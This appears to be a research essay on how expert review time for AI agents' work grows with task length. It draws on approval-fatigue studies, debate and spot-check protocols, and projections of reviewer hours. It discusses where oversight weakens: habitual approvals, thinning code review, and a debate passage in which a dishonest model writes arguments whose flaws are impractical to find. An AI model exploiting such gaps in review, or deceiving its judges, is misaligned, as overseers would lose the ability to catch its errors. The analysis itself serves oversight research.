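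The finished summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books. Many read like lists of events. Each step can fairly summarize the text it was given even when the final summary misses the point of the book. A remark in chapter 2 may explain the murder in chapter 30, but a reviewer who sees only chapter 2 has no reason to object when the summary omits the remark. GPT-3 is long out of date, but reviewers who check each step separately would still have no way to spot such omissions with a better model.

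### How people supervise agents in practice

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it run without asking. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

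Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who keep using a tool for 750 sessions may also have trusted it more from the start. People also interrupt for reasons other than review. In 32% of interruptions, users gave Claude missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stopped it because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude classified the interruptions, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

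The study also covers much shorter stretches of work than the 10-hour interval in the example. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. Even if Claude worked five times as fast as a person, 45 minutes of its work would correspond to a task length of less than four hours.

Approving each action becomes less practical as tasks grow. On Anthropic's API, people were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

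Human intervention was still common on longer tasks in 2026. In September, OpenAI reported that humans had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks its agents completed successfully in the previous six months. The figure comes from an AI classifier and counts a one-line hint the same as an hour of debugging. It also doesn't show how many of the tasks would have succeeded without help.

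OpenAI's 35% success rate on tasks of this length in October, by contrast, counts only tasks that agents completed without human intervention, so the other 65% either failed or involved a person. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that the rate had been 13% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. These two jobs would probably need different review intervals.

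### Whether frequent reviews wear people out

Mitchell and colleagues object that frequent approvals make oversight worse. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, an effect known as approval fatigue. People who mostly supervise also get less practice at the work, so they gradually get worse at judging it. And because developers can use approvals to train agents, careless approvals may reward plans that are easy to skim.

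Their position paper reports no new experiment and relies on older research on automation, studies of people using other AI tools, and developers' own accounts of supervising agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) has more direct evidence from people who review code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, the approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub Copilot's code and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of code by another agent, Devin. Of the reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five points, 65% became more likely to approve. They also examined the code less closely, which suggests habit and not just justified trust. But the data are records of ordinary work, so better code could explain part of the rise.

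Fatigue can also make the growth exponent for review time look low. Mitchell and colleagues list it as a warning sign when review time doesn't rise as an agent's work gets more complex.

The obvious response is to ask people less often and at better-chosen moments. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks for approval five times with one that asks 300 times. By the 300th request, the reviewer is approving out of habit, so the system with more reviews can be less safe.

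Asking a reviewer about a few actions instead of all of them helps only if the system picks the right ones. Suppose one of 300 actions is harmful, and a reviewer would catch it 90% of the time if asked about five actions that include it, but 20% of the time if asked about all 300. Asking about five is safer only if there is more than a 22% chance that the harmful action is one of them. Five actions chosen at random would include it less than 2% of the time.

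There is little evidence that systems can choose well. Cursor uses an AI classifier to screen agents' actions, and reports that only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user even once. Some of its business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions the classifier lets through. Anthropic's experienced users, who approve fewer actions and interrupt more, also seem to fit the reply, but Anthropic didn't measure how many errors they missed.

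Mitchell and colleagues accept much of this reply. They recommend letting agents take routine actions within set limits and grouping related changes into one review. They doubt this is enough, because better tools can't fully prevent fatigue in long sessions. They also want breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice doing the work without AI.

Planted errors could help settle the disagreement. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing reviewers with seriously wrong proposals and blocking the proposed actions before they take effect. A team could plant the same errors under several review schedules and see whether people catch fewer when they review more often.

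Approval fatigue is a more obvious problem for hundreds of quick approvals than for four long reviews of a 40-hour task, but milestone reviews can also become frequent when one person supervises several agents at once, as many people do. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. An agent five times as fast as a person reaches a 10-hour milestone every two hours, so someone supervising four such agents would have 16 reviews to do in an eight-hour day. The fixed time for those reviews would total 5 hours 20 minutes, and the reading would take another 16 hours.

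## Does review time grow slower than, in step with, or faster than task length?

The milestone examples used an assumed constant rate of six minutes of reading per hour of task length, so reading time grows linearly, with an exponent of 1. There are also good reasons to expect slower or faster growth, and more than one can apply to the same task.

### Reasons for each growth rate

Review time grows more slowly than task length when the reviewer can leave out a larger share of longer work, either by checking only the outcome or because the deliverable is compact. For example, an agent might do a month's worth of work comparing suppliers and hand over a two-page report. If the client only needs to know whether the chosen supplier meets the price and delivery terms, review time depends on the report rather than the month of work. Patwardhan and colleagues report that at least half of GDPval's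 220 graded tasks had exactly one deliverable file, although the tasks varied widely in length. But a single file can be any length, so this is weak evidence that deliverables stay compact. The fixed time needed to learn the background also makes review time grow more slowly than task length, mainly on short tasks.

Whether sampling slows the growth of review time depends on whether the reviewer wants to estimate an error rate or find a single fatal error. If 5% of a deliverable's parts are wrong, a random sample of the same size estimates that rate about as well for 100,000 parts as for 1,000, so review time stays constant. If only one part is wrong, the reviewer needs to check 95% of the parts for a 95% chance of finding it, which means 950 out of 1,000 or 95,000 out of 100,000, so review time grows linearly with the number of parts.

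Growth is also linear when every part needs inspection and the parts take about equally long to inspect.

Review time grows faster than task length when the reviewer has to check every part of the work against every other part. Work with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling n roughly quadruples the number of pairs to check. This matters most for work such as a contract, where any clause could contradict any other. If each part can conflict with only five others, there are 5n/2 pairs to check, and review time grows in step with task length.

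Extra graders or extra rounds of review can also push the exponent above 1. The agent in the error-detection example makes an average of 2 serious errors in a 4-hour task and 16 in a 32-hour task. If each round of review finds and fixes 70% of the remaining errors without adding new ones, it takes three rounds to bring the average below 0.1 for the shorter task and five for the longer one. If reviewers reread everything at the same speed in every round, the longer task takes about 13 times as much review time for 8 times the length, an exponent of about 1.25.

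The table combines three of these effects in a hypothetical case. The reviewer spends 30 minutes on the background, six minutes on each hour-long part of the work, and six seconds on each pair of parts. The last column gives the exponent if the task length doubles from the value in that row.

| Task length | Background | Reading the parts | Comparing pairs | Total review time | Exponent over the next doubling |
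|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 6 minutes | None | 36 minutes | 0.23 |
| 4 hours | 30 minutes | 24 minutes | 36 seconds | 55 minutes | 0.57 |
| 16 hours | 30 minutes | 1.6 hours | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours | 0.98 |
| 64 hours | 30 minutes | 6.4 hours | 3.4 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.39 |
| 256 hours | 30 minutes | 25.6 hours | 54.4 hours | 80.5 hours | 1.74 |

The exponent is 0.48 for tasks of 1 to 16 hours and 1.28 for tasks of 16 to 256 hours, even though the reviewer works the same way throughout. A careful study of the shorter tasks could therefore find sublinear growth and a careful study of the longer ones superlinear growth, and both would be right about the tasks they covered.

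### Liang's case for linear growth

Liang argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that human effort grows in proportion to the size of a task. The model treats a task as E small decisions and divides human effort, H, into four parts:

H = specification + verification + correction + decomposition

Specification means telling the agent what is wanted. A share ν of the decisions is "novel", meaning that the agent can't reliably guess what the person wants, so specification takes effort proportional to νE. Verification requires inspecting at least a fixed share of the output. Correction is also proportional to E, because small errors add up and a person has to step in at regular intervals. Decomposition means breaking the task into pieces that the agent can handle. With a constant c for each of the last three parts, the total is:

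H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

If a task involves a steady number of decisions per hour, E is proportional to task length. A better agent lowers the coefficient, in Liang's terms, but H still doubles when E doubles, so the exponent stays at 1.

Liang illustrates this with simulations of up to 5,000 decisions. People spend 0.84 units of effort per decision in one setting, and 0.36 with a more capable agent that corrects most of its own errors. The fitted exponents for the four settings lie between 0.999 and 1.004.

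These exponents come from a simulation, not from measurements of people. The simulation treats decisions as independent and adds a fixed amount of effort each time somebody specifies, verifies or corrects one, so twice as many decisions must take twice as much effort on average. Liang acknowledges that linearity is "assumed into the model" and that the simulations don't prove it. Liang also cites real studies, such as a METR trial in which AI tools made 16 experienced developers 19% slower across 246 tasks, but that trial measured whether AI saved time, which concerns the coefficient, not the exponent.

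Verification is also a small part of the simulated effort. Of the 0.84 units per decision, specification takes 0.30, correction 0.49 and verification 0.05. With the more capable agent, verification takes 0.02 of the 0.36. Total human effort could therefore grow almost linearly over this range even if review time didn't. Liang chose the values for verification effort rather than estimating them from data.

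The model has five assumptions, and Liang considers what would happen if each one failed.

| Assumption | If it is false | Resulting growth |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions are roughly independent | One high-level instruction can settle many smaller decisions | Specification may grow slightly more slowly than E |
| Each decision is either novel or routine, and a constant share is novel | The agent guesses some decisions right part of the time | Still linear |
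| Verification requires inspection | A program can check the result | Verification takes constant time |
| People know what they want before the work starts | They work out what they want as they see results | At least linear |
| The agent doesn't learn during the task | The share of novel decisions falls as the task goes on | Specification may grow only logarithmically |

Learning during a task would have the largest effect on how much a person has to specify. If the chance that a decision is novel falls as 1/t, where t is the number of decisions so far, a person has to specify about 7.5 decisions in a task with 1,000 decisions and 8.2 in a task with 2,000. Liang considers such learning the most likely way for the theory to fail, but wrote in March 2026 that no system could do it.

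Of the relaxed assumptions, only machine checking directly slows the growth of review time. The others that allow sublinear growth reduce the effort of giving instructions. A reviewer who specified only eight of 2,000 decisions may still have to inspect all 2,000.

Liang replies that machine checks don't remove the linear term from total effort, because checking whether a result is correct doesn't reveal what the correct result would be. That is true of a new product, but an existing program can supply most of the specification, as Bun's old code and tests did in its port to Rust.

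A short goal can also leave many requirements unstated. Liang gives the example of asking an agent to spend $10,000 building an app that brings in $100,000 a year. A bank statement would show whether the app earned that much, but the client might still reject it if it were legally dubious or collapsed after six months. If longer projects have more of these unstated requirements, the reviewer has more to check, even when the stated goal takes no longer to verify. This seems right for many business tasks, though not for making a program faster or proving a stated theorem.

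Liang's argument for linear verification is weaker. A perfectly trusted agent would need no checking, but Liang says that learning how far to trust an agent takes experience proportional to the task's size. But a company can use what it learned on earlier tasks to check the next one less closely. Whether that is safe depends on how similar the tasks are.

The assumption of independent decisions also rules out review time growing faster than task length, because a reviewer never has to compare two decisions. In Liang's separate model of teams, however, each pair of people has to coordinate. In Liang's example with the strongest AI, the fastest team for a task of size 5,000 has about 18 people. If the task doubles in size and the team grows to its new best size of about 26, total effort roughly doubles. If the team doubles too, total effort rises by a factor of 2.7, which is an exponent of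 1.4. Total review time could also grow faster than task length if each reviewer takes a fixed amount of work and has to compare notes with all the others.

### What makes checking expensive

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* gives a formula for the cost of verifying a task that doesn't include task length at all:

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience

Feedback delay is the time until somebody learns whether the result was right. It ranges from milliseconds for code that won't compile to years for an investment in a new company. Experts can check work faster because they can often predict how something will turn out without waiting.

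Experienced reviewers also cost more, so hiring them doesn't always save money. If doubling a reviewer's experience raises their wage by 40%, verification costs 30% less, but if it raises their wage by 130%, verification costs 15% more. The paper calls the second case a potential "verification cost disease".

The formula treats feedback delay as a period of liability, during which an error can go unnoticed and somebody remains responsible for it. An investor might spend two days reviewing a company and then wait seven years to learn whether the decision was sound. The wait makes the decision risky, but it isn't time an expert spends on review. The paper doesn't test the formula against measured review times.

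The formula gives no single growth exponent because feedback delay doesn't have to rise with task length. A 40-hour optimisation can have a result within a minute, while a two-hour hiring decision may take a year to judge. If delay rose in proportion to task length, the cost of verification for a given expert would grow linearly. Slow feedback can also lengthen the review itself, because a reviewer who can't wait for the outcome has to study the reasoning instead.

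*Some Simple Economics of AGI* also predicts that experience will become scarcer. People learn to judge work partly by doing routine work early in their careers, and agents are taking over that work. With fewer experienced reviewers, each review would take longer or cost more. That would raise the coefficient a, but would change the exponent only if reviewing long tasks depended more on experience than reviewing short ones.

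### The theoretical case from debate

The most extreme theoretical case for review time growing slower than task length comes from debate, a proposal in which two AI models argue about an answer and a person judges. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that the number of human judgements can stay constant however long the work is.

In their simplest protocol of this kind, one model writes out every step of its work. A second model points to one step it claims is wrong, and the human judge checks only that step. If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, so an honest second model can always find one to point to. If every step is right, the judge will reject any claim that one is wrong. The judge therefore checks one step whether the transcript has a hundred steps or a million.

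People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the paper also has a version for uncertain judgements. In its example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes one study for a clear flaw and estimates that three quarters of people would agree. If the opponent disputes the estimate, human raters look at that study alone, and the first model wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

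The number of judgements in this version grows as K², where K measures how much the final answer depends on people's judgements. If the chance of a "yes" to each question shifts by at most one percentage point, the chance of a final "yes" shifts by at most K points. For a task with T steps, K can be anything from a constant to roughly T:

- If K stays constant, the number of judgements stays constant.
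- If K grows as T^0.25, the number grows as T^0.5.
- If K grows as T^0.5, the number grows linearly, so debate no longer gives sublinear growth.

Even a constant number of human judgements can be very large. With K at 1, the protocol as printed calls for about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The researchers chose the protocol's constants to make the proof work, and their Lean version uses different ones, so the figure isn't an estimate of what debate would need in practice.

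The result holds only if the work comes with a transcript that people could have checked in full, given enough time. The models must predict human judgements accurately, the honest model must be able to find the faulty step, and the judge must be right about that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list fallible judges as an open problem. They also discuss "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest model can quickly write an argument whose flaw would take an honest model an impractically long time to find.

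Even when these conditions hold, a constant number of judgements doesn't guarantee constant review time. A rater can judge the disputed caffeine study without reading the other studies, but a rater judging one line in a large program may need to understand much of the program first. If the amount of code the rater must understand grows with task length, so does the time for that single judgement. The researchers designed the human judgements for training. When people use the trained system, it accepts an answer without human review if the opposing model finds no fault.

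*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits a judge must read, including those that locate the alleged error. It proves that this number grows with the logarithm of the input size for a very broad class of problems, and that it can't grow more slowly if every bit of the input matters. A million-bit input requires reading about 20 bits, and doubling the input adds about one. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether debates between real language models would show the same growth.

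Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that the two models in a debate may not be equally capable and that both may be untruthful. They replace debate with a single model and spot checks. Their method works if the final answer would stay the same even when a small share ε of the judgements behind it were wrong. In their most efficient version, a person has to check on the order of 1/ε judgements, however many there are in total. If the answer would stay the same with 1% of the judgements wrong, the person checks on the order of 100.

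Spot checks are enough when a few errors barely change the result, as with an average of 10,000 survey responses. But one wrong step can invalidate a 10,000-step proof, so ε would have to be below 1/10,000 and sampling would no longer save any work. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof with a single model can be efficient for every computation of this kind. Roughly, if the answer depends on every judgement being right, the person has to check them all. Chen and colleagues suggest building in redundancy, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This makes the result less sensitive to individual errors but requires more judgements.

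### Why averages from different studies can't settle it

Finding out how review time actually grows with task length requires measuring both on the same tasks, because theory can only show what is possible. OpenAI should already have this data for GDPval, since the formulas in the GDPval paper's appendix use a separate task length and review time for each task. The paper itself reports only the average review time.

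Those records could show fairly precisely how review time grows with task length, but only for ranking deliverables as GDPval's graders did. Half of GDPval's 220 graded tasks take between 2.4 and 10 hours, and the rest are spread well beyond that range. If review times typically vary by a factor of two among tasks of the same length, fitting a line to the logarithms of review time and task length would give the exponent to within about 0.1, which is enough to tell 0.5 from 1. There would still be no way to know whether the graders were equally thorough on long tasks. METR's post leaves out the review times that open-source maintainers recorded for it, and those times cover only small patches.

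Comparing the averages from different studies is much less informative. Suppose the true exponent is b in both studies, but reviewers in the second study do a different kind of judging, so that the coefficient changes from a₁ to a₂. The exponent calculated from the two averages is then:

apparent exponent = b + log(a₂/a₁) / log(L₂/L₁)

The last term reflects the difference in how thorough the reviewers are, not how review time grows with task length. If tasks in the second study are four times as long and its reviewers are three times as thorough, the apparent exponent is 0.8 too high.

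Comparing GDPval with the accept-or-reject decisions in the Remote Labor Index gives an exponent of about −1.5. Comparing GDPval with PaperBench gives about 1.0 to 1.7, depending on which GDPval average is used and whether grading a replication takes 12 hours or 30. If the true exponent were 1, the first comparison would mean the Remote Labor Index evaluators did about one fortieth as much checking per hour of task length as GDPval's graders. This is quite possible, since they could stop at the first disqualifying flaw. But a true exponent of 0.5 fits the same figures if they did about one twentieth as much.

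Even within a single study, the measured exponent can be too low if the study limits review time or excludes unwieldy work, or if reviewers skim long work.

### An experiment that could measure the exponent

A fair test would have the same experts review work from tasks of 1, 4, 16 and 64 hours. This 64-fold range would limit the error from uneven thoroughness. If reviewers were three times as thorough on the longest tasks as on the shortest, the estimated exponent would be too high by about 0.26, compared with 0.8 for a fourfold range.

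The researchers would choose tasks from one field and time skilled people doing them, because estimated lengths could be wrong. They would plant serious errors at the same rate per hour of task length, with the same mix of wrong facts, omissions and contradictions between distant parts at every length. Some deliverables should have no planted errors, so that reviewers can't assume there is something to find. Each expert would review the different lengths in a random order, because otherwise fatigue or practice could look like an effect of length.

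Reviewers would work without a time limit and log each error when they found it, because they don't know how many errors there are and so can't tell when they have found 80% of them. The researchers could then compare across task lengths how long each reviewer took to reach 80%. The same logs would show how long it took to get down to one missed error, which is a stricter standard for long work. If reviewers never reached 80% on the 64-hour tasks, the researchers would know only that reaching it takes longer than the time the reviewers spent.

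Timing should start when the expert first sees the task, and background reading should be recorded separately from checking. This would show whether a low exponent came from a fixed amount of reading time that makes up a smaller share of the total on longer tasks. Comparing the four lengths would also show whether the exponent changes with task length, as in the invented case above.

Suppose 20 experts each review one deliverable of every length, and each review takes a quarter of the task length. The reviews would take 425 expert hours. If there were five different deliverables at each length, each reviewed by four experts, getting one successful baseline per deliverable would take another 850 hours, assuming people succeeded half the time and failed attempts ran to full length. The total would be 1,275 hours, not counting the time needed to plant errors. By comparison, grading one model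 on GDPval takes at least 1,980 hours.

Repeating the experiment with work from a weaker and a stronger agent would test Liang's claim about coefficients and exponents. If Liang is right, review time should be lower with the stronger agent by the same proportion at every task length. The researchers would have to include the agents' own errors as well as planted ones, because a stronger agent's mistakes may be harder to spot. They would therefore need to check the work much more thoroughly beforehand to establish which errors were present, and the 64-hour deliverables would take the longest to check.

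## Projecting expert review hours per task as agent task lengths double

Nobody has measured the growth exponent for long agent tasks, so a projection of review hours has to try several values. It also needs a starting task length and a doubling time, neither of which is known precisely. The doubling time, D, is the number of months it takes for the length of tasks that agents can do to double.

### How fast task lengths are growing

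In January 2026, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. On its older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, so the result depends partly on which tasks METR uses. Newsroom America reports a doubling every four months. The scenarios below assume a four-month doubling time, with seven months (the average since 2019) as a slower alternative.

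The projections start from 16 hours because METR warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. METR added longer tasks in November, but Kinniment and colleagues still say the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Measurements just below 16 hours are also imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of growth at the four-month rate.

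Past doubling times may also be a poor guide to future ones. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. For the models, 30-minute tasks were barely harder than 2-minute ones, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a horizon of 5 or 6 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes. About two fifths of the doublings between them came below 30 minutes, whereas all future doublings will come above it, where progress is harder.

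OpenAI reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate on real research tasks at the company rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Curves fitted to each month's two figures suggest that the task length at which agents succeed a third of the time grew nearly fourfold in those seven months, close to METR's trend, but that the length at which they succeed 80% of the time grew only from about 13 minutes to about 16. These are crude extrapolations from two points each, though they fit Naam's claim that the 80% horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts. A team that delegates only what agents can do reliably might see its task lengths grow far more slowly than the scenarios assume.

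Growth could also speed up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR investigation at Anthropic, published on 5 November. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Those scores aren't time horizons, and the four-month figure may already include some of the acceleration. If it doesn't, and time horizon growth sped up by the same factor, horizons would double about every two months.

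### Three scenarios for review hours per task

If agents take on tasks as long as their horizon, task length after t months is:

L(t) = L0 × 2^(t/D)

Here L0 is the length today. Putting this into the power law for review time, R = a × L^b, gives:

R(t) = R0 × 2^(bt/D)

Suppose task length doubles every D months and review time grows as task length raised to the power b. Review time then starts at R0, the time needed to review today's tasks, and doubles every D/b months. If D is four months, review time doubles every eight months when b is 0.5, every four months when b is 1, and about every 3.3 months when b is 1.2.

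The projection starts from GDPval, where an average task of 404 minutes took 109 minutes to review. A 16-hour task is 2.4 times as long, so if review time grows in proportion to task length (b = 1), it takes 4.3 hours to review.

| | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task length, doubling every 4 months** | 16 hours | 128 hours | 1,024 hours |
| Review time at b = 0.5 | 2.8 hours | 7.9 hours | 22 hours |
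| Review time at b = 1 | 4.3 hours | 35 hours | 276 hours |
| Review time at b = 1.2 | 5.1 hours | 62 hours | 755 hours |
| **Task length, doubling every 7 months** | 16 hours | 53 hours | 172 hours |
| Review time at b = 1 | 4.3 hours | 14 hours | 46 hours |

The table presents scenarios, not forecasts. It shows what would follow if agents were doing six-month tasks in two years, which isn't certain. GDPval's longest task takes 100 hours, so the last column is far outside anything its graders reviewed.

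Projected review time after two years ranges from 22 to 755 hours depending on the exponent b, a 34-fold difference. At b = 1, changing the doubling time from four months to seven makes a sixfold difference. Better measurements of how review time grows with task length would therefore narrow the range more than better measurements of how quickly agent task lengths double.

The kind of judgement matters at least as much. Evaluators in the Remote Labor Index could stop at the first disqualifying fault, and at its review ratio a 1,024-hour task would take under seven hours to judge if b = 1. GDPval's graders ranked complete deliverables, which is closer to what a client needs before accepting good work, but ranking doesn't require finding every serious error.

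### Review hours per hour of work

Review time per task can rise without raising total review time, because each longer task contains more work. At b = 1, the review ratio stays the same as tasks get longer. Suppose a company gives agents 1,024 hours' worth of work. Reviewing it takes 276 expert hours whether it is split into 64 tasks of 16 hours or assigned as a single task, although the single review is less convenient because one person would need about seven weeks to do it. Total review time rises only if the company has agents do more work. If it still assigns 64 tasks when each has grown to 1,024 hours, the total rises 64-fold, to about 17,700 hours.

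At other exponents, total review time depends on task length even when the total amount of work stays the same. Each doubling of task length multiplies the review ratio by 2^(b − 1), which cuts it by 29% at b = 0.5 and raises it by 15% at b = 1.2. The next table shows how much agent work experts can review in 1,000 hours, measured in the hours a skilled person would need to do that work.

| Length of each task | Work covered at b = 0.5 | Work covered at b = 1 | Work covered at b = 1.2 |
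|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 5,700 hours (357 tasks) | 3,700 hours (232 tasks) | 3,100 hours (195 tasks) |
| 128 hours | 16,200 hours (126 tasks) | 3,700 hours (29 tasks) | 2,100 hours (16 tasks) |
| 1,024 hours | 45,700 hours (45 tasks) | 3,700 hours (3.6 tasks) | 1,400 hours (1.3 tasks) |

At b = 1.2, the pool covers less than half as much work with the longest tasks as with the shortest, so a company short of reviewers would do better to split long projects into smaller tasks where it can. At b = 0.5, it should combine small tasks into longer ones instead, because the pool then covers more work.

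### Hours per accepted deliverable

Reviewers also spend time on work they reject. If they accept a share p of deliverables, and a rejection takes as long as an acceptance, then:

expert hours per accepted deliverable = R / p

An agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on about half of 16-hour tasks, so at b = 1 each accepted deliverable takes 8.6 hours of review instead of 4.3.

OpenAI's figures show how much review time per accepted result can change in a few months. At GDPval's ratio of review time to task time, a six-hour research task would take 1.6 hours to judge. If reviewers accepted exactly the tasks on which agents succeeded, they would have spent 12.5 hours per accepted result at March's 13% success rate, more than twice as long as doing the task by hand, and 4.6 hours at October's 35% rate. Real review at OpenAI may be much quicker, since a failed training run is often obvious.

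The acceptance rate also affects which task lengths are worth delegating. If the same agent's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, it succeeds on half of 16-hour tasks and 80% of 3.2-hour tasks. The table shows the review time per hour of accepted work.

| Growth exponent b | 16-hour tasks, half accepted | 3.2-hour tasks, 80% accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 1 | 32 minutes | 20 minutes |
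| 1.2 | 39 minutes | 17 minutes |

With an exponent of 1 or more, people save review time by giving agents tasks well below their 50% horizon. With an exponent of 0.5, tasks at the horizon take less review time overall, even though half of them fail. The table doesn't include the time people spend dividing a project into shorter tasks and combining the results.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

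Anthropic's October 2026 study of its workforce, by Nathan Wilmers, Regina Catipon, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, shows the demand on people's attention at a company that uses agents heavily. It combines company records with surveys and 17 interviews. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* reports that the hours worked by agents passed those worked by humans in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed themselves were working six times as many hours as those employees.

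The study assumes that people work 40 hours a week. For agents, it adds up the running time of every agent and of any helpers it starts, leaving out waits of over 30 minutes. Six agent hours could therefore represent much more than six hours of human work if the agents worked quickly, or much less if they repeated steps without making progress.

Agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person's next instruction. This suggests that people can't keep up with their agents, but it doesn't measure review time, because someone may leave a session open while doing other work or sitting in a meeting. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that time in meetings rose by 20%. Leaving an agent waiting also does little harm compared with a hurried review that misses an error.

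Press accounts differ on how long non-technical employees would need to read everything their agents produce. Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) puts it at more than half a working day per week, while Diario TI puts it at more than half a working week. In a 40-hour week, that means more than 4 hours or more than 20. Employees could fit in 4 hours fairly easily, but 20 would leave much less time for their other work. Both figures cover only reading, not tracing claims to their sources or correcting mistakes.

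The evidence is firmer that supervision takes up more of people's work with AI. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes one engineer describing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

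Code changes per engineer also rose 5.1-fold between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, and contracts per legal employee rose 3.1-fold, according to TechRadar. At b = 1, more work means more total review even if no task gets longer. In an earlier study of its staff, Anthropic found that Claude Code completed about 20 actions before needing human input, up from about 10 six months before. None of these figures relates review time to task length, so they can't show which exponent applies.

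### What gave way at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the best record of a company running short of reviewers. The company is a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of code changes they merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

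The company reached its target in the tenth month. By April 2026, it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with about 90% of them labelled as written by AI. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
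| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Based on the shares in the table, the number of pull requests that received written human comments rose by about two thirds, while the number that received none quadrupled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so reviewers would have needed more time to read each one as carefully as before.

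He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. This is some evidence that much of the skipped review would not have caught serious problems. But these measures can miss security holes, code that is hard to maintain and bugs that take months to surface. Reviewers can also read code carefully and approve it without commenting, so the fall in written comments may overstate the fall in checking.

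AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Much of that time may have been spent waiting in a queue, so the increase doesn't show that reviewers worked 20% longer. He and colleagues also didn't measure task length, and a 61-line change is much smaller than a 128-hour project. When the amount of work outgrew the pool of reviewers, the company they studied reviewed less of it, and less thoroughly, instead of adding all the extra hours needed. Its records of review time would therefore probably have suggested a misleadingly low exponent.

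### Why the scenarios may be too high

Better tools can cut review time, but a one-time reduction only postpones the problem if the exponent b stays the same. If b = 1 and task lengths double every four months, halving the time for every review offsets four months of growth, and a tenfold reduction offsets 13 months. At b = 0.5, the same reductions offset twice as many months.

Outcome checks can stop review time from growing with the length of the work, and they help most where agents are improving fastest. Newsroom America reports that METR's November results show continued exponential gains on some tasks but weaker performance on those that call for judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, where models did worse than people. If the longest tasks that agents can do are mostly ones a program can check, experts will have to read much less than the table suggests. Sumner's time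 supervising the port of Bun was about 2% of the estimated task length. At that rate, a 1,024-hour task would take about 23 hours to supervise, close to the b = 0.5 scenario.

AI reviewers help less with work that somebody has to read. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, found that 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct. A panel of three AI reviewers criticised 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but made only 46% of its specific criticisms. The researchers conclude that AI reviewers should supplement a human panel, not replace it. Used that way, they improve the review but may not save the humans any time, since somebody still has to find the roughly one in five AI-only points that are wrong.

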